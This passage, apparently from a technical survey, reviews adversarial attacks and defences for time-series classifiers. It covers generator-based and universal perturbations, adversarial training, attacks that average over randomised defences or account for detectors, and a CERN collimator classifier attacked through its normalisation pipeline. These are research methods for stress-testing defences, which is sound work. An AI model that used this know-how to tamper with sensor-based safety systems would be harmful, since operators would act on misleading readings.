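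Wang and colleagues also measured how close each adversarial example stays to its original class. Their camouflage coefficient divides the distance to the centre of the true class by the distance to the centre of the wrongly predicted class, after adjusting for the spread of each class. A value below 1 means the series is still closer to its true class. TSFool averaged 0.81, and the next best attack 0.88. But an attacker who wants to alter one particular heart trace may find no suitable misclassified series nearby, and the standard version of TSFool does not attack every series.

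### One pattern for every series

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every series. To find it, the attacker maximises the average loss over a collection of series while keeping the pattern within the budget. This requires gradients from the target or a surrogate, or many queries. The attacker can then apply the pattern without querying the model or seeing the series first, so a tampered sensor could add it to a live signal.

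The disadvantage is that one pattern has to work on many series. In a two-class linear model, any fixed pattern shifts every score by the same amount, so a pattern that makes Robusta look like Arabica also makes Arabica look more like Arabica. This is enough for an attacker who only wants to pass Robusta off as Arabica, but it can't cause errors on both classes. In a neural network, the gradient varies from series to series, so one pattern could cause errors on both, though usually less reliably than a perturbation made for each series.

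Alignment matters too, because each position in a coffee spectrum always stands for the same wavelength, whereas heartbeats can fall anywhere in a trace. A universal pattern for heart traces would have to work wherever the beats fall.

### GENADA

A generator also does most of its work in advance, but tailors the perturbation to each series. GENADA, published in August 2026, trains one directly against a two-class target. The target's weights stay fixed, and the generator G produces the perturbation

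δ = ε · tanh(G(X))

The tanh function keeps every change within the budget. Training adjusts G to minimise the target's cross-entropy loss for the opposite class, which raises the probability of the wrong answer. During an attack, the sign function replaces tanh, so every measurement moves by the full ε. Another version, iGENADA, applies G repeatedly in smaller steps.

The generator in *GENADA* needs no gradients or queries during an attack, but training the main version requires the target's gradients throughout, because the loss reaches the generator only through the target. *GENADA* describes its setting as black-box, which is therefore true only of the attack stage. It also cites successful attacks in which the generator and target had different architectures, but these do not show that a generator can fool a network it was not trained against.

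The table shows the share of predictions that each attack changed, with budgets between 0.3 and 0.4.

| Dataset | Target | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
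| GunPoint | ResCNN | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

The single-pass generator beat iterative FGSM in three of the nine cases. In one of these, the PowerCons LSTM, the iterative attack had evidently failed, and in another the generator led by 0.4 percentage points. The comparison also favours the generators, because each of their figures is the best result from several architectures. GENADA is therefore usually somewhat weaker than the iterative attack, though often close to it.

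Once trained, GENADA perturbs each series with one forward pass through the generator, while iterative FGSM needs ten forward and backward passes through the target. But training also requires passes through the target. On PowerCons, which has 180 training series, 200 epochs take 36,000 passes in each direction, enough for iterative FGSM to attack 3,600 series. Training usually levelled off after 10 to 100 epochs, which take as many passes as attacking 180 to 1,800 series with iterative FGSM. GENADA's speed is therefore useful only to an attacker who has many series to perturb or has to perturb them in real time.

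A distilled version needs less access to the model. It runs iterative FGSM once on each training series, stores the perturbations and trains the generator to reproduce them. With ten steps per series, this takes 6,130 gradient computations on Strawberry and none afterwards. The best distilled generators nearly matched iterative FGSM on Strawberry, which has the most training data of the three datasets, but did less well on PowerCons. A black-box attack could also supply the stored perturbations, which would remove the need for gradients, but the experiments used only iterative FGSM.

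## Adversarial training as a defence

The attacks described so far all target a network whose weights are already fixed. Adversarial training changes the weights so that fewer perturbations succeed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n training series, while their method minimises the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation of each one:

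min over w of (1/n) · [sum over i of (max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(w, Xᵢ + δᵢ, Yᵢ))]

Here w is the network's weights, and δᵢ is a perturbation of the training series Xᵢ, whose correct class is Yᵢ. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network. If the maximum cross-entropy loss for a series is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class a probability above one half under every perturbation within the budget. Training can only approximate this maximum with an attack, so a low training loss does not prove that a network is robust.

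A linear classifier shows how the objective changes the weights. Suppose series of class A have a value of 1 at one time step and 0.05 at 100 others, and series of class B have the negatives of these values. A classifier that adds up all 101 values gives class A a score of 6. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can lower the large value to 0.9 and every small one to −0.05, which reduces the score to −4.1 and flips the prediction. In the attacked series, the 100 small values point to the wrong class, so adversarial training pushes their weights towards zero. A classifier that uses only the large value has a score of 1 before the attack and 0.9 after it.

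### One training iteration

For a deep network, each iteration has four stages:

1. Draw a small batch of training series.
2. Hold the weights fixed, move each series to a random point within the budget, and run PGD against the current network.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed series with their original labels, and update the weights to reduce it.
4. Discard the perturbed series, so that the next batch faces an attack on the new weights.

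The third stage updates the weights while holding each perturbation constant, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because at the exact maximum a slight change in the perturbation has almost no effect on the loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since ReLUs have a kink at zero and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

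Adversarial training must compute its perturbations against the network's current weights. Pialla and colleagues computed their smooth perturbations only once, before retraining, so their networks never trained against perturbations designed for the new weights.

### Choices and cost

An ordinary weight update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so adversarial training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. The factor is 2 for FGSM, 8 for PGD with seven steps and 41 for PGD with 40 steps.

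Adversarial training with FGSM can fail badly when the perturbation budget is large. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that a single step produces. They did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. At smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. For time series, budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 may already be too large, because the single-step attack in *GENADA* missed most of the adversarial examples that the iterative attack found for a convolutional network on GunPoint.

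To check whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations either. One random start per iteration is enough for training, because each series gets a new start the next time it appears.

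If the steps are too few or too small to reach ε, the network trains against a smaller budget than the stated one. For handwritten digits, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 and seven steps of 2. Robustness may not extend far beyond the training budget. On the digits, accuracy dropped sharply once the test budget slightly exceeded it.

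The network's size also matters, because a decision boundary that stays some distance from every training example is more complicated than one that only separates the classes. A small network trained against PGD assigned every digit to the same class, although the same network was accurate after ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples alone, but some methods also use the clean series. One of them, TRADES, minimises

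J(f(X), Y) + β · max D(f(X), f(X′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean series X. The second penalises the largest difference D that an attack can create between the network's outputs for X and for the perturbed series X′. A larger β puts more weight on robustness.

Adversarial training can also start from a trained network instead of random weights. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning a convolutional network that helps to align a crystal used to steer stray particles out of a beam. Fine-tuning on PGD examples raised robust accuracy by 4.7% to 18.6%, depending on the budget, and clean accuracy by 0.4%. The researchers also found that fine-tuning worked better than adversarial training from scratch, but they published no figures for that comparison. Fine-tuning usually needs fewer weight updates,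 so training with a strong attack may take the least compute this way.

### Robustness on images and handwriting

Adversarial training has worked well on images. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and a robust accuracy of 89.3% under their strongest attack. But on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was only 45.8%. Clean accuracy there was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

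The claims for adversarial training held up against the attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine depended on making gradients useless to the attacker instead of removing adversarial examples. The new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

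An early time-series benchmark from 2020 used CharacterTrajectories, a dataset of 2,858 pen movements. Each series has 206 time steps and three channels, and the task is to recognise which of 20 letters the person wrote. The researchers normalised the data and trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3. They then attacked each network with FGSM, PGD, random noise and two black-box methods, at budgets from 0.05 to 0.3.

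This was a demanding test for its time. PGD started from ten random points and took 100 steps from each, enough to cross the whole budget. The attacks also used the true labels, so unlike the 2019 attacks on the UCR archive, they could not accidentally correct a misclassification. The strongest attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy almost to zero. Adversarial training and TRADES each made the network much more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks.

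Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.16% to 95.40%, adding 24 errors among the 869 test series. With TRADES, clean accuracy fell from 97.70% at β = 0.1 to 95.05% at β = 1 and 88.61% at β = 10, while robustness rose. Layers designed to remove noise from the network's internal features had helped on images, but here they slightly reduced both clean and robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training. The researchers reported consistent results on several other datasets but published figures only for CharacterTrajectories. That dataset has 1,383 training series, far more than most UCR datasets, so the benefit could be smaller on the archive.

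### Training with an alignment distance

A network trained on L∞ perturbations may still be vulnerable to changes of other kinds, such as shifts in timing. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, addressed this with RO-TS, which keeps the min-max objective but replaces the limit on each measurement with a penalty on the distance after alignment. The attacker maximises

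J(w, X + δ, Y) − λ · D(X, X + δ)

DTW would be an obvious choice for D, but it uses only the cheapest alignment, so its gradient can jump when a different alignment becomes the cheapest. RO-TS uses the global alignment kernel, which combines the costs d₁, d₂, … of all possible alignments:

D = −ν · ln(e^(−d₁/ν) + e^(−d₂/ν) + …)

If three alignments have distances of 1, 2 and 3, the DTW distance is 1. The kernel distance is 0.59 at ν = 1 and almost exactly 1 at ν = 0.1. With a small ν, the kernel distance therefore approximates the DTW distance and remains smooth.

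Computing D exactly takes time proportional to T², so RO-TS estimates the sum inside the logarithm from a random sample of alignments. The gradient of the logarithm divides by this sum, so random errors in the estimate bias the gradient. For example, if the true sum is 1 and the estimates alternate between 0.5 and 1.5, their average is correct, but the average of their reciprocals is 1.33 instead of 1. RO-TS reduces this bias by keeping a moving average of the estimates for each training series. It also stores each series' perturbation and improves it by one step whenever the series is used again, instead of running a full attack at every iteration.

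Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the method converges, but their proof assumes that neither the attack nor the training can get stuck at a poor solution, which is not guaranteed for deep networks. They also report sampling 15% of all alignments, but two series of 97 steps have more than 10⁷⁰ possible alignments, so they presumably sampled from a much smaller set.

In tests with FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise, RO-TS was more accurate than adversarial training with FGSM or PGD on most of the nine datasets shown. Replacing the kernel with Euclidean distance made RO-TS clearly worse on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, but made little difference on synthetic_control and a dataset of speech movements.

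RO-TS beat PGD training even under PGD attacks, which is surprising because PGD training minimises the loss from those attacks. Overfitting to small training sets or a poorly chosen training budget might explain this result. The tests also included no attacks that shift or stretch the series in time, where an alignment distance should help most.

### One network against an average of six

Adversarial training is expensive, so cheaper defences are attractive. In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, published in 2025, Yi Han placed an extra layer in front of InceptionTime. The layer changes each series in one of five ways:

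- adding uniform noise to about three quarters of the measurements
- setting about half of the measurements to zero
- setting short segments to zero
- adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3
- smoothing the series

Unlike ordinary data augmentation, this layer stays active when the network classifies new series. The main defence trains six networks, one with each of the five kinds of layer and one without any, and averages their outputs. A "shuffled" version uses a single network and picks one of the six options at random each time. Han also tested distillation, which trains a second network on softened probabilities from the first.

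The table shows accuracy on the UCR archive, with a test budget of 0.1 for the attacks.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Distillation | Shuffled layer | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.823 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.621 | 0.839 |
| FGSM | 0.486 | 0.579 | 0.480 | 0.589 | 0.629 |
| BIM | 0.453 | 0.577 | 0.483 | 0.539 | 0.543 |
| PGD | 0.437 | 0.538 | 0.457 | 0.543 | 0.559 |
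| Gradient Method | 0.478 | 0.556 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.561 |
| SWAP | 0.463 | 0.509 | 0.580 | 0.573 | 0.581 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.446 | 0.520 | 0.571 | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| Training time (ordinary = 1) | 1 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.5 |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy under PGD by 10.1 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. The average of six was better on both measures and took less than a third of the training time. It also did better under every other attack except BIM. Adversarial training therefore looks like the worse choice, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

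One problem with the comparison is that it sets a single adversarially trained network against the average of six networks. Averaging usually improves accuracy even without an attack. The six networks had a mean clean accuracy of 0.783, and the best of them, the ordinary one, reached 0.823, but averaging them gave 0.839. PGD lowered the accuracy of the average by 28.0 points and that of the adversarially trained network by 26.9. The average therefore stayed ahead under PGD only because it started from a higher clean accuracy. The same is true of ResNet18, which Han tested on a subset of the archive, where the average led by 5.6 points on clean data but by only 2.5 under PGD. A fairer test would compare the average with averages of six ordinary networks and of six adversarially trained ones.

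The adversarial training may also have been too weak. It used 40 steps of PGD, and the only step size given for PGD is 0.0005, in the description of the test attacks, which start within ±0.001 of the original series. If training used the same settings, no measurement could move by more than 0.021 during training, about a fifth of the test budget. Five steps of 0.025 would have covered the full budget with about six times the computation of ordinary training. The reported factor of 22 therefore reflects a very inefficient attack, not adversarial training in general. On ResNet18 the factor was 38, close to the 41 expected from counting passes.

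Some of the test attacks were probably weak as well. PGD reduced the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet18 to 49.5%, barely below the 50.0% under a single FGSM step. In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, the iterative attack left accuracy 12.7 points lower than FGSM did. SWAP also did more damage than PGD to the adversarially trained InceptionTime, although PGD is designed to find the highest loss within the budget. Counting a series as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all six attacks would give a lower and more realistic figure for every defence.

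### Attacking a randomised defence

Han argues that the added layer protects the network because the gradient an attacker computes no longer aligns with the gradient when the network classifies the series. That would explain why an attack fails, but it would not show whether successful perturbations exist. Athalye and colleagues identified randomness that misleads the attacker this way as one form of gradient obfuscation.

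Their remedy is to attack the network's average output over the random draws. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can proceed as follows:

1. Draw several random versions of the layer, typically 10 to 30.
2. Compute the gradient through the layer and the network for each draw.
3. Average the gradients, take one PGD step in the direction of the sign, and clip the result to the budget.
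4. Repeat with new draws, then test the finished series on draws that the attack did not use.

Suppose three draws give gradients of +3, −1 and −1 for one measurement. The average is +0.33, so the attacker should raise the measurement. An attack that takes the sign of one draw at a time would lower it in two steps out of three. The layer that sets measurements to zero also makes their gradients zero, so a single FGSM step computed from one draw leaves about half of the series unchanged.

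Han's paper does not describe averaging over draws. However, the iterative attacks apparently ran for 1,000 steps, which would cancel some of the randomness if every step used a new draw. At 0.0005 per step, a measurement would reach the edge of the budget even if its gradient had the right sign in only 60% of the draws. The iterative results are therefore more credible than the FGSM result, but they cannot replace an attack on the averaged output. Part of the robustness may also be real, since training with noise can make a network less sensitive to small changes.

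The number of draws also matters for scoring. *Stochastic Security* (2020), a paper on another randomised defence, argues that a fair test must treat the averaged output as the classifier and use enough draws to estimate it accurately. With too few draws, a lucky one can be mistaken for a successful attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes a similar difficulty for the attacker, who must estimate how often each of two perturbations works to choose the better one.

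To check whether the attack is faulty, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing the random choices and attacking the resulting deterministic network. If the attack still fails, it probably contains a mistake. If it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and measure how much the success rate falls. For the average of six, it would also be useful to compute perturbations on the ordinary network and apply them to the whole group. If these did more damage than attacks on the group itself, the group's gradients would be misleading.

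Randomness can also help an attacker who can try again. If the classifier misclassifies a perturbed series in 20% of draws, submitting it ten times gives an 89% chance of at least one error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, in use and in testing.

A certified guarantee would not depend on any particular attack. In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) use an ensemble to work towards such guarantees and describe the available defences for time series as limited.

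### Detection and filtering

Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and look for signs of tampering in the data. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) checks incoming data with a Fourier transform to find changes spread across the whole series and a wavelet transform to find brief ones. It uses the higher of the two tampering estimates, then chooses a classifier that resisted similar attacks on similar data. Other detectors flag a series if simplifying it changes the prediction or if an autoencoder reconstructs it poorly. A defender can also filter every series to remove perturbations. But if the filter barely changes genuine series, an attacker can run it normally and compute the gradient as if it left the series unchanged, a method that Athalye and colleagues used against several image defences. Detectors are also vulnerable because an attacker can include their output in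 the attack's objective, as Sokerin and colleagues did. Tests on standard FGSM or PGD examples therefore show only how well a detector or filter works against an attacker who does not know about it.

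## Measuring robustness when the data are normalised, padded and windowed

Most of the UCR experiments added perturbations to series that were already z-normalised. In a working system, noise or tampering usually changes the raw measurements before the system normalises them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (April 2026), Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues measured how much this difference matters for a classifier at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

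### Aligning a crystal

CERN's Large Hadron Collider accelerates protons or heavy ions around a 27-kilometre ring. Some particles stray into a halo around the beam, where they can damage the machine or heat a magnet until it stops superconducting. A crystal collimator is a bent crystal that steers these particles into an absorber. It works only if they enter nearly parallel to the crystal's planes of atoms, which then guide them round the bend, an effect called channelling. According to D'Andrea, Azzopardi and colleagues, in *Prospects to Apply Machine Learning to Optimize the Operation*, the angle has to be within 2.5 microradians, which is equivalent to 2.5 millimetres over a kilometre.

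To find the angle, operators slowly rotate the crystal and watch two beam-loss monitors, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. When channelling begins, losses usually fall at the crystal and peak sharply at the absorber. The two recordings form a two-channel time series, which a convolutional network classifies as "channelling", "no channelling" or "partial well", a shallower trapping effect that operators do not want. Experts labelled 1,689 windows from hundreds of scans. The network classified 278 of the 296 test windows correctly, a clean accuracy of 93.9%.

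The network receives only a window of the most recent measurements in the scan. With each new measurement, the window moves forward one step and the network classifies it again. According to CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC*, the length of the window depends on how sharply the crystal bends and how far it turns each second. The software z-normalises each channel using the window's own mean and standard deviation, then pads the left with zeros to a length of 630. A window of 400 measurements therefore starts with 230 zeros.

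Fink and colleagues were concerned about noise rather than sabotage. A false detection could end the scan at a poor angle, and a missed detection would force the operators to repeat the scan. Adversarial attacks are useful here for searching for the most harmful noise that could plausibly occur.

### Series that no signal could produce

A window of three raw measurements, [2, 4, 6], has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so the network receives [−1.22, 0, 1.22] after normalisation. If an attack on the network's input adds 0.12 to every value, the input becomes [−1.10, 0.12, 1.34]. No raw signal could produce this input, because its mean is 0.12 and normalisation always produces a mean of 0. Normalising it again removes the perturbation.

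A second normalisation can also shrink a change to a single value. Raising only the last value by 0.12 gives [−1.22, 0, 1.34], which a second normalisation turns into [−1.21, −0.04, 1.24]. The last value is then only 0.02 higher than before the attack. In a window of several hundred measurements, most of a single-point change would remain, because one point has little influence on the mean and standard deviation. The second normalisation would still completely remove a constant offset or any rescaling of the whole window.

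Fink and colleagues prove that such impossible inputs exist within any perturbation budget, however small. Padding creates more of them, because an attack on the network's input can change the padded zeros, which don't represent any part of the signal.

Whether this matters depends on whether the perturbation is added before or after preprocessing. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes attackers who can alter the data after preprocessing from those who can alter it only beforehand, and considers the second case more realistic. An impossible series could come from an intruder with access to the network's input, but not from a noisy monitor.

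### Putting the preprocessing inside the attack

The remedy is to perturb the raw signal and treat the preprocessing as the first layer of the network. Researchers had already done this for other kinds of data. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) passed gradients back through the speech preprocessing to the raw audio, and *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) perturbed share prices instead of the returns computed from them.

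For the measurement x at time t in channel c, the CERN attack uses

x′ₜ,c = xₜ,c + σ_c · (ε_shared · uₜ + ε_own · vₜ,c)

Here σ_c is the standard deviation of that channel in the original window. The attacker chooses u and v, whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. The values of u apply to both channels, while each channel has its own values of v. Each attack step has four stages:

1. Add the noise to the raw window.
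2. Compute the new mean and standard deviation of each channel, and normalise with them.
3. Set the padding to zero.
4. Run the network, and pass the gradient of the loss back through all these operations to u and v.

The gradient therefore accounts for how changing one measurement alters every normalised value. The search is ordinary PGD, so Fink and colleagues could use two standard attack libraries, Foolbox and ART, without modifying them.

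Because the noise is scaled by the window's standard deviation, adding it to the raw signal has the same effect as adding it to the normalised signal and normalising again. It is important that normalisation happens during the search, not after it.

The shared noise represents fluctuations in the beam, which reach both monitors at once, and the channel-specific noise represents the electronics. From recordings of normal operation, the researchers chose budgets of 0.10 standard deviations for the shared noise and 0.02 for the channel-specific noise. If the standard deviations are 50 units at the crystal and 200 at the absorber, a shared fluctuation can raise the crystal reading by up to 5 units and the absorber reading by up to 20 together. The channel-specific noise can move them by up to another 1 and 4 units, respectively.

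An ordinary L∞ limit of 0.12 would also let the attacker lower the crystal reading by 6 units while raising the absorber reading by 24. The shared noise cannot do this, because it moves both readings in the same direction. This restriction matters for a classifier that looks for losses falling at one monitor and rising at the other.

### Results on 296 windows

After each attack, the researchers ran the altered windows through the full pipeline. They counted the attack as successful only if the prediction still changed and the perturbation was allowed. The table compares robust accuracy before and after this check.

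| Attack | Library | Before check | After check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Full method | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Mean and standard deviation held fixed | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Padding open to change | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Preprocessing included, but one limit of 0.12 for all noise | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Naive attack on the network's input | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

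The naive attack appeared to change the prediction for 268 of the 296 windows, but only 69 of these changes passed the check. Without the check, the classifier would have seemed almost useless under slight noise.

Leaving out part of the preprocessing also weakens the attack. With the mean and standard deviation held fixed, ART found 66 apparent adversarial examples, of which 39 were real. When it could alter the padding, it found 84, of which 24 were real. The full method, also using ART, found 48. The incomplete attacks evidently used much of their budget on changes that the pipeline later removed. Omitting preprocessing steps can therefore make robust accuracy look too low before the check and too high after it.

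The choice of noise also affects robust accuracy. With the preprocessing included, replacing the shared and specific noise with a single limit of 0.12 lowered robust accuracy from 0.794 to 0.669, a difference of 37 windows. This is probably because the single limit lets the attacker move the two channels in opposite directions.

Fink and colleagues highlight a gap of about 70 percentage points between the naive attack (0.095) and the full method (0.794), but the two differ in both preprocessing and permitted noise. The check alone accounts for 67 of those points.

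After the check, the naive attack still had eight more successes than the full method. The researchers say the check covered the padding and the limit for each channel, so it may have accepted noise that did not fit the division into shared and specific parts. If the noise in all 69 of the naive attack's successes did fit that division, the full method must have missed at least eight vulnerable windows.

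### An upper bound

Robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper bound on the true value, because the attack may miss harmful perturbations. When the ART and Foolbox libraries ran PGD with the same settings on the same 296 windows, ART gave a robust accuracy of 0.838 and Foolbox gave 0.794. ART therefore counted at least 13 vulnerable windows as robust, and a better search might lower Foolbox's figure as well.

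The figure is still more generous because the study counts a window as robust if the attack cannot change the prediction, even if the prediction was already wrong. If all 18 misclassified windows were robust in this sense, only 217 windows (73.3%) would be both correctly classified and robust.

However, the most harmful noise is unlikely to occur by chance, so the classifier's accuracy in daily use could be much higher than 0.794.

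A formal verifier provides a lower bound on robustness. It computes ranges guaranteed to contain every output the network could give for perturbations within the budget. If the correct class has the highest score throughout these ranges, no attack within the budget can succeed. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical tools save time by computing wider ranges than necessary, so they often fail to prove that a robust input is robust.

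*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 200 image-classification problems chosen because both approaches had failed on them. PGD had not found an adversarial example for these images even with 1,000 restarts, and a basic verifier had not proved that none existed.

Normalising each window with its own statistics (z-normalisation) makes verification harder because the mean and standard deviation change with the noise, and the calculation involves squares, a square root and a division. Batch normalisation is easy to handle because its mean and standard deviation are constants once training ends, so it only rescales and shifts the ranges, as *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) shows.

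Suppose each measurement in the three-point window can move by 0.2, about 0.12 standard deviations. Simple interval arithmetic treats the last measurement, the mean and the standard deviation as if they could vary independently, and gives a range of 0.81 to 1.84 for the last normalised value. The true range is 1.14 to 1.30, because raising the last measurement also raises the mean and the standard deviation. The computed range is therefore more than six times as wide as the true one before the data reach the network.

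Transformers have a similar step called layer normalisation, which uses the mean and standard deviation of each position's features. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) compares one-layer models of Yelp reviews with and without the division by the standard deviation. Removing the division increased the average perturbation that the verifier could certify from 0.019 to 0.483 in L2 norm, while accuracy changed only from 91.7% to 91.5%. Removing it from the CERN classifier would be a bigger change, since the network's input would then include the size of the losses as well as their shape.

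Verifiers have improved since then. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extended a leading verification method to operations such as the multiplications in LSTMs and transformers. The extended method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. The competition also included convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from windows of sensor data, but these contain only convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs. The image transformers in the 200-problem benchmark used batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation.

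More recently, *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) derived rules for carrying bounds through normalisation in networks that solve physical equations. Verifying the CERN pipeline may therefore be possible, but the bounds would be useful only if they stayed tight across hundreds of measurements.

### Fine-tuning the classifier

Fink and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on PGD examples. The table gives clean accuracy in the first row and robust accuracy in the others.

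| Shared budget | Specific budget | Before | After | Gain in windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.939 | 0.943 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 | 55 |

The gain at the largest budget is far too big to be due to chance in the test sample. It is also the least relevant to the collider, because the researchers regarded the middle budget as a cautious upper limit on plausible noise. At the middle budget, the attack could change 61 windows before fine-tuning and 41 after.

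These figures are all upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds may be larger or smaller than the true gain. Part of the measured gain might arise because fine-tuning made the network harder for PGD to search. Testing the network with a different kind of attack, such as one that needs no gradients, would help rule this out.

After fine-tuning, the number of clean windows classified correctly rose from 278 to 279. The researchers suggest that the adversarial examples acted as extra training data, which is plausible for such a small training set, but a difference of one window is too small to show an improvement. The result does suggest that fine-tuning caused no large loss of clean accuracy.

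### Perturbations that persist across windows

Operators watch how the class probabilities change across windows as the crystal turns, so one isolated error may do little harm, but an error that lasts for many windows is more likely to mislead them.

Attacking each window separately cannot show whether this happens. Consecutive windows share all but one of their measurements, and separate attacks might raise a shared measurement in one window and lower it in the next, but no single recording could contain both changes. Fink and colleagues therefore define an adversarial sequence as a run of consecutive adversarial examples in which every measurement keeps the same perturbation. They call the sequence smooth if the class probabilities change only slightly from one window to the next.

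Once the attacker has fixed the perturbation of one window, they can change only the newest measurement in each of the two channels in the next window. To prove that the sequence of errors must end there, a verifier would have to show that no allowed change to these two numbers causes another error. This is a much smaller problem than verifying a whole window, although both numbers still affect the normalisation of the other measurements. Finding the longest sequence of errors that any perturbation could cause is harder, because the attacker can also change all the earlier measurements.

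Errors are likely to persist from one window to the next. Moving a window of 400 measurements forward by one step replaces only one of them. The network's convolutions and global average pooling also make it largely insensitive to where a pattern occurs. A perturbation that moves through the window with the signal should therefore keep most of its effect. But an error that depends on the exact position of a pattern, for example at the edge of the padding, might disappear after one step.

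The researchers tested this on one scan that contained all three classes. They optimised a single perturbation to cause errors in as many windows as possible between positions 190 and 205, using the same budget as in the main experiment. The predictions there changed from "channelling" to "partial well", while the rest of the scan looked unchanged. The probabilities also moved smoothly, although the attack did not require it, so the curve would have looked to an operator like a real partial well.

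The result comes from one chosen scan, so it shows that such sequences are possible but not how common they are. The attack also used the whole recording, including measurements that a person tampering with a live signal would not yet have seen. Even so, it casts doubt on a natural safeguard for automatic alignment, acting only when several consecutive windows agree. All 16 windows in the targeted region contained much of the same perturbed data, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the prediction was correct.

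## How adversarial training regularises a classifier

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CharacterTrajectories, raised it slightly on handwritten digits and left it almost unchanged for the CERN classifier. A single mechanism could explain all three results. Adversarial training penalises steep responses to the input, which raises clean accuracy if those responses come from chance patterns in the training set and lowers it if they reflect real differences between the classes.

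### A penalty on steep responses

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the series X. For a small budget, the worst perturbation is roughly the FGSM step, which adds about ε|gₜ| to the loss at each time step t, so

worst-case loss ≈ J(X) + ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_T|)

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient. Adversarial training therefore minimises roughly the clean loss plus a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input. With an L2 budget, the penalty is the L2 norm of the gradient. If half of each batch is clean, the penalty's weight falls from ε to ε/2.

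Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on small colour photographs by training some networks on adversarial examples and others with an explicit gradient penalty. At matching strengths, the networks had nearly the same gradients, vulnerability and accuracy, even when the adversarial examples came from PGD. A moderate penalty barely affected clean accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly beyond a certain strength. The approximation should be less reliable at the budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 used in *GENADA*, where a single gradient was often a poor guide.

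For a linear classifier with logistic loss, the worst case has an exact formula. Let the margin m be the score in favour of the correct class, so that the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The attacker can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights:

worst-case loss = ln(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

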